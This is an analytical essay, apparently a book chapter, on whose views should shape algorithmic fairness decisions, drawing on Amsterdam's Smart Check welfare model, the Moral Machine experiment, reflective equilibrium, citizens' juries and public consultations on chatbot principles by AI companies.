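Welfare recipients in Amsterdam objected to the project itself more than to its formula. Research on child-welfare scores like Allegheny County's suggests that whether people raise such objections depends on what researchers ask them.

For *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services* (2019), Brown and colleagues held workshops with 83 people, including families involved in the child-welfare system, agency staff and service providers. They found that people were uncomfortable with algorithms largely because they already distrusted that system, and suggested that agencies could make them more comfortable through openness and better communication. Two of the researchers had helped develop the Allegheny tool. That doesn't make the findings wrong, but an agency that already plans to use a score has an interest in making people comfortable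 with it. Better communication about the algorithm would not address the complaint of a parent who believes that caseworkers remove children too readily.

Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, built an interface that let people examine cases and a model's predictions, and interviewed them as they used it to find out what they thought was fair. This gives people much more to consider than a rating scale does, and lets them explain why two families who look alike in the data are different. But the exercise assumes that there will be a predictive model.

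*Imagining New Futures Beyond Predictive Systems in Child Welfare* (Stapleton et al., 2022) describes seven workshops in which 35 people who had been affected by the child welfare system or worked in it discussed whether agencies should use predictive models at all. Participants worried that the models would continue or worsen existing problems. They proposed using data to support families instead, as well as remedies that needed little or no technology.

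The three studies involved different people and methods, so the change in answers could have several causes. But residents who want an agency to spend its money on childcare can't say so if it asks them only which error rates to equalise. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised Amsterdam, made a similar proposal when he asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied.

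### Being informed, being consulted and being in control

In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on US government programmes for poor neighbourhoods, published *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, which ranks forms of participation by how much power they give people. On the bottom two of its eight rungs, manipulation and therapy, officials try to win people over or change their attitudes. The next three are informing, consultation and placation, which Arnstein called tokenism because officials keep the right to decide. People gain real power only on the top three: partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

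| Case | What affected people could do | Closest rung |
|---|---|---|
| Job applicants in New York City | Learn that an employer will use a tool | Informing |
| Child-welfare workshops | Tell researchers what they think | Consultation |
| Amsterdam's Participation Council | Advise, and win some changes | Placation |
| The Pittsburgh food charity's algorithm | Train or write a model that votes on each donation | Partnership |

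The placements are debatable. The food charity's participants shared control over who received each donation, but the non-profit still owned the system. The committee that set the US lung weights is harder to place, because some patients took part in its consultation, but professionals and officials made the final decision.

The ladder measures power, only one of the things people might want from taking part. A group could control an algorithm completely and use it to treat another group badly, and many benefit recipients would rather have a correct decision than a seat on a committee. The ladder also doesn't settle whether affected people have a moral claim to the higher rungs. It is most useful for checking an organisation's claims. When a city says it "involved residents", for example, one can ask what would have happened if the residents had said no.

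Sloane and colleagues (2020), in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn of "participation-washing", in which organisations use consultation to make a system look legitimate. They add that many people already take part in machine learning without recognition or fair pay, for example by labelling data. Birhane and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, see more promise in participation but also worry that powerful organisations can co-opt it.

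Amsterdam's Participation Council made a real difference to the design of Smart Check by getting age removed from the model, which would have treated it as a sign of possible error. But the city worked on the project for another 20 months after the council told it to stop. In its account on openresearch.amsterdam, the city nevertheless concludes that citizen participation "played a crucial role" in development, and notes that the concerns that ended the project reflected those of the council. The concerns did match, but the account overstates the council's power. Groot Wassink stopped the project only after a pilot on real applicants, which the council had wanted to prevent.

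The consultation on Smart Check was therefore more than decoration, though it is fair to say that the city took the advice it could use and set aside the rest. Outsiders can judge this only because Amsterdam disclosed what the council recommended and what the team changed. They can't do the same when a company surveys its customers but publishes neither their answers nor its response.

The timing of a consultation also matters, because a team that has spent two years on a model will find it much easier to delete an input than to abandon the project. Amsterdam could have asked both councils in 2019 whether it should score applicants at all, when it would have lost almost nothing by dropping the project. It could also have shown them the figures for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants and asked them to choose between the four metrics.

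Amsterdam discontinued the Participation Council in 2024. Van der Vliet says the council had always considered the caseworkers' process discriminatory too. The city promised a report on bias in that process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

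## Whose judgments ought to count?

Amsterdam's Participation Council could advise the city about Smart Check but could not stop it. Whether it should have had more power depends on why people's views about fairness matter. Those views may be evidence of what is fair, make a decision legitimate, or affect whether people accept it. Companies and public bodies often cite people's opinions without saying which of these reasons they are relying on, although each calls for a different use of the data.

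### Evidence, legitimacy and acceptance

Suppose a lender asks borrowers whether its model may use their postcodes. Joe says yes because he doesn't realise that postcodes in his city reveal a lot about race. If the lender wants evidence of what is fair, it should discount Joe's answer, or explain the facts and ask him again. If it wants a legitimate decision, Joe may be entitled to the same say as everyone else, however little he knows. If it only wants to predict complaints, it should record his answer as it stands, because Joe will act on what he believes.

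Opinions are better evidence when people know the facts, have nothing to gain from the answer, and reach their views independently. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that when people judge independently, a majority vote magnifies their tendency to be right or wrong. If each of 1,001 people has a 55% chance of judging correctly, the majority will be right about 99.9% of the time. If each has a 45% chance, the majority will be wrong just as often. People who share a prejudice don't judge independently, so asking more of them adds little evidence, and a small, well-informed panel can be more useful than a poll of a million.

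Legitimacy concerns who has the right to decide. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, note that an unpopular law can still be legitimate in a democracy if the public helped make it, for example by electing the legislators. They also think public support counts to some extent in a policy's favour. But a survey differs from a vote because respondents may not know that anyone will act on their answers, other people have no chance to take part, and nobody can vote the researchers out.

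Acceptance is the most practical of the three reasons. Szafran and Bach cite research that links perceived fairness to trust in algorithms and satisfaction with them, and suggests that unfair systems in the workplace may weaken employees' commitment. But an institution that cares only about acceptance will listen most to people who can leave. A bank may lose a customer who thinks its model is unfair, whereas a welfare claimant, whose complaint may be just as valid, has no other agency to turn to.

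### Four objections

A survey can show that most people believe a rule is fair, but it can't establish on its own that the rule is fair, because people are sometimes wrong when they believe this. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) adds that combining people's preferences doesn't help, because the result is still a fact about preferences.

This argument is sound, but an institution can supply the missing moral premise. It might say that when informed and impartial people from different backgrounds agree that a rule wrongs someone, their agreement is a reason to think it does. A critic then has to dispute this premise, which is hard to reject completely. Savulescu and colleagues point out that ethical theories also rely on the intuitions of a few philosophers, and that framing can sway philosophers too. The argument from legitimacy needs a different premise, that people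 should have a say in the rules they live under, which can hold even when their opinions are mistaken.

A headcount also gives opinions that rest on prejudice the same weight as any others. Prejudice never justifies treating anyone worse, so a headcount can favour a rule that nothing justifies. Savulescu and colleagues cite studies in which many people would save compatriots before foreigners, and some discriminated by race, class or disability. The philosopher Peter Singer concludes that we should set aside our intuitions about particular cases altogether.

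Engineers, officials and philosophers have prejudices, just as the public does, and theirs can enter a system without anyone noticing. Researchers can at least examine the public's views openly, by asking for reasons, correcting factual mistakes, and checking whether an answer changes when they swap the groups involved. Someone still has to decide which views count as prejudice, and that person may be wrong.

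People may also ask for too little. The philosopher Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), compared such people to the fox in the fable, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The economist Amartya Sen cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which 48.5% of widowers but only 2.5% of widows described their health as poor or indifferent. Sen thought the widows complained less because they had learned to expect less, not because they were healthier.

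People who have long had little may lower their expectations, and their satisfaction with a system may then reflect those expectations rather than good treatment. A high fairness rating from them is therefore weak evidence that the system treats them fairly. A claimant who is used to waiting three months for benefits may call a two-month delay fair, even if other claimants wait a week.

But officials could misuse this objection to dismiss anyone who is more content than they expect. Savulescu and colleagues cite evidence that disabled people often report high satisfaction with their lives, and that other people, including doctors, are bad at predicting how they would feel if they became disabled. It would be arrogant to assume that it is the disabled people who are mistaken. It is better to check what people say against independent facts, such as waiting times and medical tests, and to tell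 them what others receive before asking again. Lowered expectations are also no reason to discount complaints, and if anything, a complaint from someone who expects little deserves more attention.

The remaining objection is that a majority can approve a harm it will never suffer, because majority rule counts everyone equally while an algorithm's mistakes may fall mainly on a few people. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) showed in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* that averaging people's preferences doesn't fully solve this. They imagined a majority and a minority, each with its own weights for judging outcomes, and a machine that used the average of everyone's weights.

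If both groups report their weights honestly, the minority wins less than its proportionate share of disputes, and its share shrinks as the groups' views diverge. In their model, each set of weights points in a direction, and the angle between two directions measures disagreement:

share of disputes the minority wins = angle between average and majority / angle between minority and majority

For a minority of 30%, this is 26% of disputes if the groups disagree on half of all cases, but only about 13% if they disagree on five in six. The majority can also exaggerate its views to cancel out the minority's influence. Whenever both groups settle on fixed strategies that neither wants to change, the majority wins every dispute.

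Averaging still protects an honest minority better than a vote on each case, which the minority would always lose in this model. A system could instead pick one person at random for each dispute and follow her view. The minority would then win 30% of the time, and nobody could gain by lying, but few defendants would accept a bail decision that depended on a random draw. The better reply to the objection is to limit what a majority may decide. A city could let residents vote on how many fraud inspections to fund, but not on whether inspectors may target one religion.

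### The Moral Machine

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), the largest attempt to collect moral opinions about machines, shows how these problems arise in practice. Visitors to a website decided whom a self-driving car should kill when it could not save everyone. For example, a car with failed brakes might have to hit three elderly pedestrians or swerve and kill its three passengers. Each session had 13 such accidents, and the site gathered 39.6 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

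The scenarios varied nine things at once, including the victims' age, sex, fitness, social status and number, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. The researchers estimated how much each one changed a character's chance of being saved. People most strongly preferred to save humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Being young instead of old raised a character's chance of being saved by 49 percentage points, so people chose to save the younger side about three times in four. They had weaker preferences for saving women, fit people and people of high status.

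The researchers sorted 130 countries into three clusters. The preference for saving the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan and Indonesia, and stronger in the Southern cluster, which includes Latin America. Even if public opinion should decide, these differences make it hard to apply. A carmaker would have to choose between a worldwide average and different rules in different countries.

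The sample was very large, but people chose to take part, and young men were overrepresented. Savulescu and colleagues are fairly reassured because preferences had the same direction in every demographic group among the roughly 490,000 people who gave details about themselves. That helps somewhat, but older people who choose to play an online game about car crashes may differ from those who don't.

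Awad and colleagues' main argument for considering public opinion is that people may refuse to buy self-driving cars, or to tolerate them on the roads, if they dislike the rules. They do not argue that the popular answer must be right. Germany's ethics commission had already ruled out distinctions based on personal features such as age, and they say policymakers need not follow the public instead. But they add that governments that refuse to favour children should prepare for a backlash when a car kills one.

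Many critics addressed a more ambitious use of the data. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) recounts how a project that began by describing preferences became a possible test of whether an algorithm acts morally. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) objects that such a test requires morally correct answers, but the data contain only popular ones. The philosopher John Harris, in *The Immoral Machine* (2019), attacks the whole plan of finding out what the public prefers and programming cars to match.

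*Why the moral machine is a monster* (2019) criticizes the Moral Machine experiment for treating answers about what one driver should do in one crash as a rule for every car. A rule has effects that a single choice doesn't. If every car spared fit people first, unfit people would face a higher risk each time they crossed a road, and some might stop going out. Surveys about one defendant or one loan applicant can also hide the effects of a general rule.

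### When people may choose equality

Participants in the Moral Machine could not ask the car to ignore a victim's age or sex. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) tested the effect of this restriction with 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. When participants had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% chose women. When a different group could also choose to treat both equally, 97.9% chose equal treatment. In a separate study, 89.9% preferred a car that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of people, to one that also considered who the people were.

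In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues objected that the options to save one group mentioned killing the other, while the option to treat both equally didn't mention killing. They also reported new data from 585,531 Moral Machine users, who had moved sliders to show how much each feature should matter, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Results for most features were similar to those of the original experiment, and users still favoured the young. But on social status, where their earlier choices had favoured executives over homeless people, the most common answer was now equality.

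The sliders provide useful evidence, but each one started at a position based on the user's earlier choices, which may have influenced where people left it. Still, the result for social status suggests that in quick decisions, people can act on a bias that they reject when they think about the rule. A designer who trained a model on the quick decisions would preserve that bias, even though many of the same people reject it.

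Equal treatment can also mean several things. *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman, 2025) distinguishes impartiality from the rule used to decide once favouritism is ruled out. Suppose a car is heading for a woman and could swerve into a man. Ignoring their sex doesn't settle what the car should do, because it could stay on course, choose at random, or alternate from one accident to the next. Staying on course is impartial, but it doesn't give the two people an equal chance of being spared.

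Paulo and colleagues offered 102 people each of these rules as an alternative to choosing a victim by age, sex or status. Staying on course was the most popular, with 76%, followed by random choice with 67% and alternation with 61%. People were much less willing to ignore age than sex or status. For age, the answer depended heavily on how researchers described impartial treatment:

| Study | Alternative to saving the young or the old | Chose it |
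|---|---|---|
| Bigman and Gray, study 1 | Treat their lives equally | 77% |
| Bigman and Gray, study 2 | Decide without considering personal features | 61% |
| Paulo and colleagues | Stay on course, choose at random or alternate | 41% |

Different people answered in each study, and the last study was small, so wording may not explain the whole difference. But the figures vary too much to show whether the public wants cars to favour children. The evidence against using sex as a criterion is stronger, because large majorities rejected it in all three studies. The figures are also a limited guide to public anger, since people may react differently to a real death than to a drawing of one.

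The Moral Machine data have more modest uses. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) uses them to test rules for collective consent, treating 137 countries as voters and 100 randomly generated policies as candidates. Such a test can show how a voting rule works on realistic disagreements without assuming that any country's preferences are right.

### Five possible judges

If opinion alone can't settle what is fair, someone still has to decide. Each of the main candidates has a claim to authority and a characteristic weakness:

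| Who decides | Principle | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| The general public | Everyone should have an equal say in rules for their society | Most people may never bear the harm |
| Decision subjects | Those whom a decision affects should help make it | Who counts as affected? |
| Experts | Knowledge and careful reasoning lead to better decisions | Who chose the experts, and for which values? |
| Elected bodies | Voters authorised them and can remove them | They may neglect minorities or technical detail |
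| Courts | People have rights that a majority may not override | Judges are usually unelected and wait for a case |

In *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness*, Wong argues that people subject to an algorithm's decisions should have a say in which fairness metric it uses. Every metric, he says, favours some people's interests over others', so an engineer who chooses one is making a political decision. Wong draws on the all-affected principle, which the political scientist Robert Dahl also supported. Under this principle, people whom a decision significantly affects should take part in making it, directly or through representatives.

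If everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, a court applying this principle to bail would have to include defendants, their children, people whom a released defendant might attack, and taxpayers who pay for jails. The political theorist Robert Goodin pointed out that who is affected depends on which options are under consideration, so someone must set the agenda before anyone knows who should vote on it. Including everyone whom any option might affect could mean including almost everyone.

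A court could give more weight to people with more at stake, but their interests conflict, and people tend to judge a rule as fairer when they do well under it. People subject to a decision are most useful as witnesses to its effects. A defendant knows what a week in jail did to her job, while a statistician or a random voter probably doesn't. If the court uses her testimony as evidence, it must respond to what she says, but it doesn't have to give her a veto.

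The general public has less direct knowledge, but it includes possible victims, future defendants and people with nothing to gain. Srivastava and colleagues defend the public's role, arguing that a metric should match people's idea of fairness. Public opinion is a better guide for choosing among defensible metrics than for deciding whether to discriminate, where a majority's preference shouldn't count.

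The case for experts is clearest on factual questions, such as how many innocent people a model will flag, and weaker on values. Cavaliere, Devolder and Giubilini (2019), writing about genome editing, describe an "elitist" approach inspired by the psychologist Joshua Greene. Experts work out in theory what policies people would prefer if they were committed to regulating fairly despite their moral disagreements. This could filter out prejudice, but an expert may attribute her own values to the ideal citizens she imagines. A government can also choose experts who already agree with it.

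Voters choose elected bodies, which is why the ACLU's auditors wanted democratic oversight of the Allegheny threshold. Elected bodies can also weigh fairness against spending on other services. But a legislature can't anticipate every way a model might change, and its members often depend on officials and engineers to explain the model. Pamuk argues in *Beyond Transparency* that explaining algorithms to individuals can leave people similarly dependent on experts, and favours explanations that help the public scrutinise power.

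Courts can protect people who will never win an election. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended this role because he thought judges were better placed than legislators to decide questions of principle. His critic Jeremy Waldron replied that judges also disagree about rights and settle their disagreements by majority vote. Waldron's reply is persuasive when reasonable people disagree about which metric to use, but less so when someone claims that an agency used false records or refused to hear an appeal, because a court can check those claims without choosing a theory of fairness.

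### From opinions to principles and back

Several proposals divide the judging among different people instead of choosing one judge. Most draw on a decision procedure for ethics that the philosopher John Rawls described in 1951 and later called reflective equilibrium. A person starts with judgments she made when informed and calm, and looks for principles that would explain them. When a judgment and a principle conflict, she revises whichever seems less secure. For example, she might think that a fraud model shouldn't use age, but also that it should use anything that predicts fraud. If age predicts fraud, she can give up the principle or the judgment, or find an exception that explains both. She continues until her views fit together.

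This method guides one person's reasoning, but people who start with different views may still disagree after using it. Savulescu, Kahane and Gyngell therefore adapted it for public policy. In *From public preferences to ethical policy* (2019), they first proposed using public preferences only after screening them for bias, and only as far as they match major ethical theories. The fuller version, collective reflective equilibrium in practice, has three main steps.

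Researchers first gather opinions and remove unreliable ones, such as answers that change with the order of the questions. Deliberators, who may include officials, ethicists, lawyers, scientists and citizens, then compare the remaining opinions with ethical theories and existing guidelines. Finally, they submit a policy proposal to the ordinary democratic process. A preference gains support when it is consistent with more theories, because people with different moral views can then accept the same policy for their own reasons.

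Savulescu and colleagues applied this to the Moral Machine with three theories. A strict Kantian view forbids trading some people off against others. Under utilitarianism, the right choice is the one that produces the most well-being overall. Under Rawls's contractualism, it is the one people would choose if they didn't know who they would be.

| Public preference | Kantian | Utilitarian | Contractualist | Result |
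|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save more lives | No | Yes | Yes | Strong claim to shape policy |
| Save the young | No | Yes | Plausibly, if the age gap is large | Needs more deliberation |
| Save women over men | No | No | No | Reject, however popular |

The method works well for explaining why a popular preference can fail, but it is less helpful when theories conflict. Savulescu and colleagues say they have no ready procedure for those cases. The result may then depend on who chose the theories. Two of the three theories on the list favour saving more lives, but adding two more that forbid such trade-offs would reverse the majority without changing any argument. The listed theories are also prominent in Western academic philosophy, and would be a poor basis for a welfare system in India.

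Their proposal to correct what people say by studying what they do is also risky. They describe a survey in which 76% of people thought self-driving cars should save the most lives. But when willingness to buy was rated from 1 to 100, a car that would sacrifice its passengers scored 19, while one that would protect them scored 50. People's purchases may show what they want for themselves more accurately than a survey does, but their survey answers may still be better evidence of what they think is fair to everyone.

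*Collective reflective equilibrium algorithmic bioethics and complex ethics* uses the method to produce an algorithm for allocating ventilators in a pandemic. Allocating ventilators resembles the decisions hospitals and agencies regularly make more than a car crash does, because doctors can write the rule in advance and review it after each case.

### Giving reasons that others can accept

Wong relies less on ethical theory. He adapts accountability for reasonableness, a framework that Norman Daniels and James Sabin developed for rationing healthcare. Health insurers can't pay for every useful treatment, and people disagree about which to fund. Daniels and Sabin therefore look for a fair procedure for deciding. Wong sees the same problem in algorithms, because no metric can satisfy every reasonable claim.

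A lender following his version would publish its fairness metric and its reasons for choosing it, and explain in plain language who gains and who loses. It would rely only on reasons that fair-minded people could regard as relevant, and would involve a broad range of those affected in identifying those reasons. It would let people challenge the choice and would revise it when new evidence appeared. A public regulator would make sure it did all this.

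The condition about relevant reasons is the vaguest, since a lender could call anyone who disagreed unreasonable. Wong discusses a replacement from the philosopher Gabriele Badano, which requires decision-makers to look for reasons that every reasonable person could accept. In practice, this means choosing the option whose strongest opponents find it least objectionable, even if another option would be more efficient overall.

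Suppose a benefits agency has 900 innocent applicants in group A and 100 in group B. Using one model, it would needlessly investigate 10% of group A and 30% of group B. Using another, it would investigate 22% of each. If the strength of a complaint depends only on a person's risk, Badano's condition favours the second model, because the worst risk anyone faces falls from 30% to 22%. But the agency would then investigate 220 innocent people instead of 120. Both models are therefore open to reasonable objections, the first from people in group B and the second from anyone who thinks the number of victims matters.

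The example shows why Wong's procedure may not produce agreement. He also assumes that the interests and preferences people bring to it are morally justifiable, so the procedure doesn't remove prejudice by itself. Its advantage is that the losing side learns why it lost and can ask the agency to reconsider, which is much more than most decision subjects can do today.

In *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, Binns argues that accountability becomes a formality if a bank may justify its model by its own standards. But if each applicant may judge the model by her own, even a careful and accurate one could fail because one person has unusual beliefs. Binns proposes that both sides appeal to public reason, the idea that rules binding everyone need justifications that all reasonable people can accept despite their deeper disagreements. Equal basic liberty and equality of opportunity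 might provide such justifications, but a religious doctrine doesn't.

This limits complaints as well as decisions. Suppose landlords used to favour tenants of one religion, and a new scoring system ends this. Tenants who lose that advantage can't demand it back, because not everyone could accept religion as a reason to give someone better housing. Binns considers the objection that anti-discrimination law already imposes such limits. He replies that lawmakers can't foresee how each system will develop, and that requiring operators to give reasons may expose violations that would otherwise go unnoticed.

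Public reason rules out some choices more easily than it selects among the rest. ProPublica could defend equal error rates by arguing that innocent people should be treated equally, and Northpointe could defend predictive parity by arguing that a score should mean the same for everyone. Each side can understand and respect the other's reason. A court would still need a vote, an official or a jury to choose between the two measures.

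### What deliberation changes

A citizens' jury is one way to make that choice. Organisers select a small group that resembles the population, pay its members, and let them question experts before they discuss a policy and vote. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer et al., 2021) describes two juries of 18 people in the United Kingdom. Over five days, each jury compared more accurate systems with ones whose decisions were easier to explain. Jurors favoured accuracy in healthcare but valued explanations at least as much as accuracy in other settings.

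A short survey could hardly have produced judgments this specific, and jurors could explain them. But 36 people can't represent every group that a system may harm, and the organisers chose the experts and the options. The votes also don't show how much deliberation changed jurors' views. In the earlier studies of model inputs, information and discussion changed some people's answers, though not necessarily for the better. Organisers can check whether they have steered a jury by running several separate juries with different experts and comparing the verdicts.

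Another approach is to have people choose principles without knowing their own position, which Rawls called the veil of ignorance. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (Weidinger et al., 2023) tested this in five studies with 2,508 participants. In one version, participants gathered wood in a group where some players had fields full of trees and others had few. They chose a principle for an AI assistant, which could either maximise the group's total harvest or help the worst-off players. Some knew their own position when they chose, and others didn't.

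People behind the veil more often chose to help the worst-off, and more often mentioned fairness when explaining their choice. Attitudes to risk and political views did not adequately explain the difference. When participants later learned their position and could choose again, those who had first chosen behind the veil were more likely to keep their choice, even when changing it would have benefited them. This is good evidence that the veil can reduce self-interest, at least when the stakes are small and the facts are clear.

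Reasoning behind a veil of ignorance doesn't always favour the worst-off. Savulescu and colleagues cite a psychological study in which choices behind a veil closely resembled utilitarian ones. This is compatible with the harvesting game's result, because the studies asked different questions. When a lifeboat can save either one person or a group of five, someone who doesn't know which of the six she is has a five-in-six chance of surviving if it saves the group. In the harvesting game, maximising the total meant helping players who already had more. The economist John Harsanyi argued that people behind a veil should maximise the average outcome, while Rawls thought they should protect the worst-off. An experiment can show which principle people prefer in a given case, but not whether Harsanyi or Rawls was right.

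A veil also can't correct false beliefs. In a study of intensive care that Savulescu and colleagues describe, people behind a veil still prioritized patients without a disability over disabled patients, even when the disability was mild. They may have greatly underestimated how good life with a disability can be. A hospital that wanted to use a veil would first need to let disabled people describe their lives.

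### When companies ask the public

AI companies have begun to ask the public how chatbots should behave. These exercises test whether an organisation will let outsiders influence a system it owns, though they don't concern loans or bail. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's suggestions. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The resulting principles overlapped by about half with those Anthropic already used, and put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility.

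Anthropic trained one experimental model on the public's list and another on the company's own list. The two did about equally well in tests of language and mathematics, and the model trained on the public's list showed less bias across nine social categories. In March 2024 the company added a principle from this exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the list it used for Claude 3, a commercial model. This was a smaller change than training a model on the public's list.

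OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people around the world, who ranked chatbot answers to sensitive questions. The company compared their preferences with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and found that people mostly agreed with it. Where they disagreed, the company adopted some changes and declined others. It published both the accepted and the rejected suggestions, so outsiders can see where it overruled the people it surveyed.

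In *“Democratizing AI” and the Concern of Algorithmic Injustice*, Lin distinguishes wider use of AI from wider participation in developing it and in governing it. More than a billion people can use chatbots without having a say in the rules. These exercises gave a small number of people some influence over development, and participants' answers could serve as evidence of what is fair or as a forecast of what users will accept. The exercises did much less to establish legitimacy, because the companies chose the participants and the questions and decided which answers to adopt.
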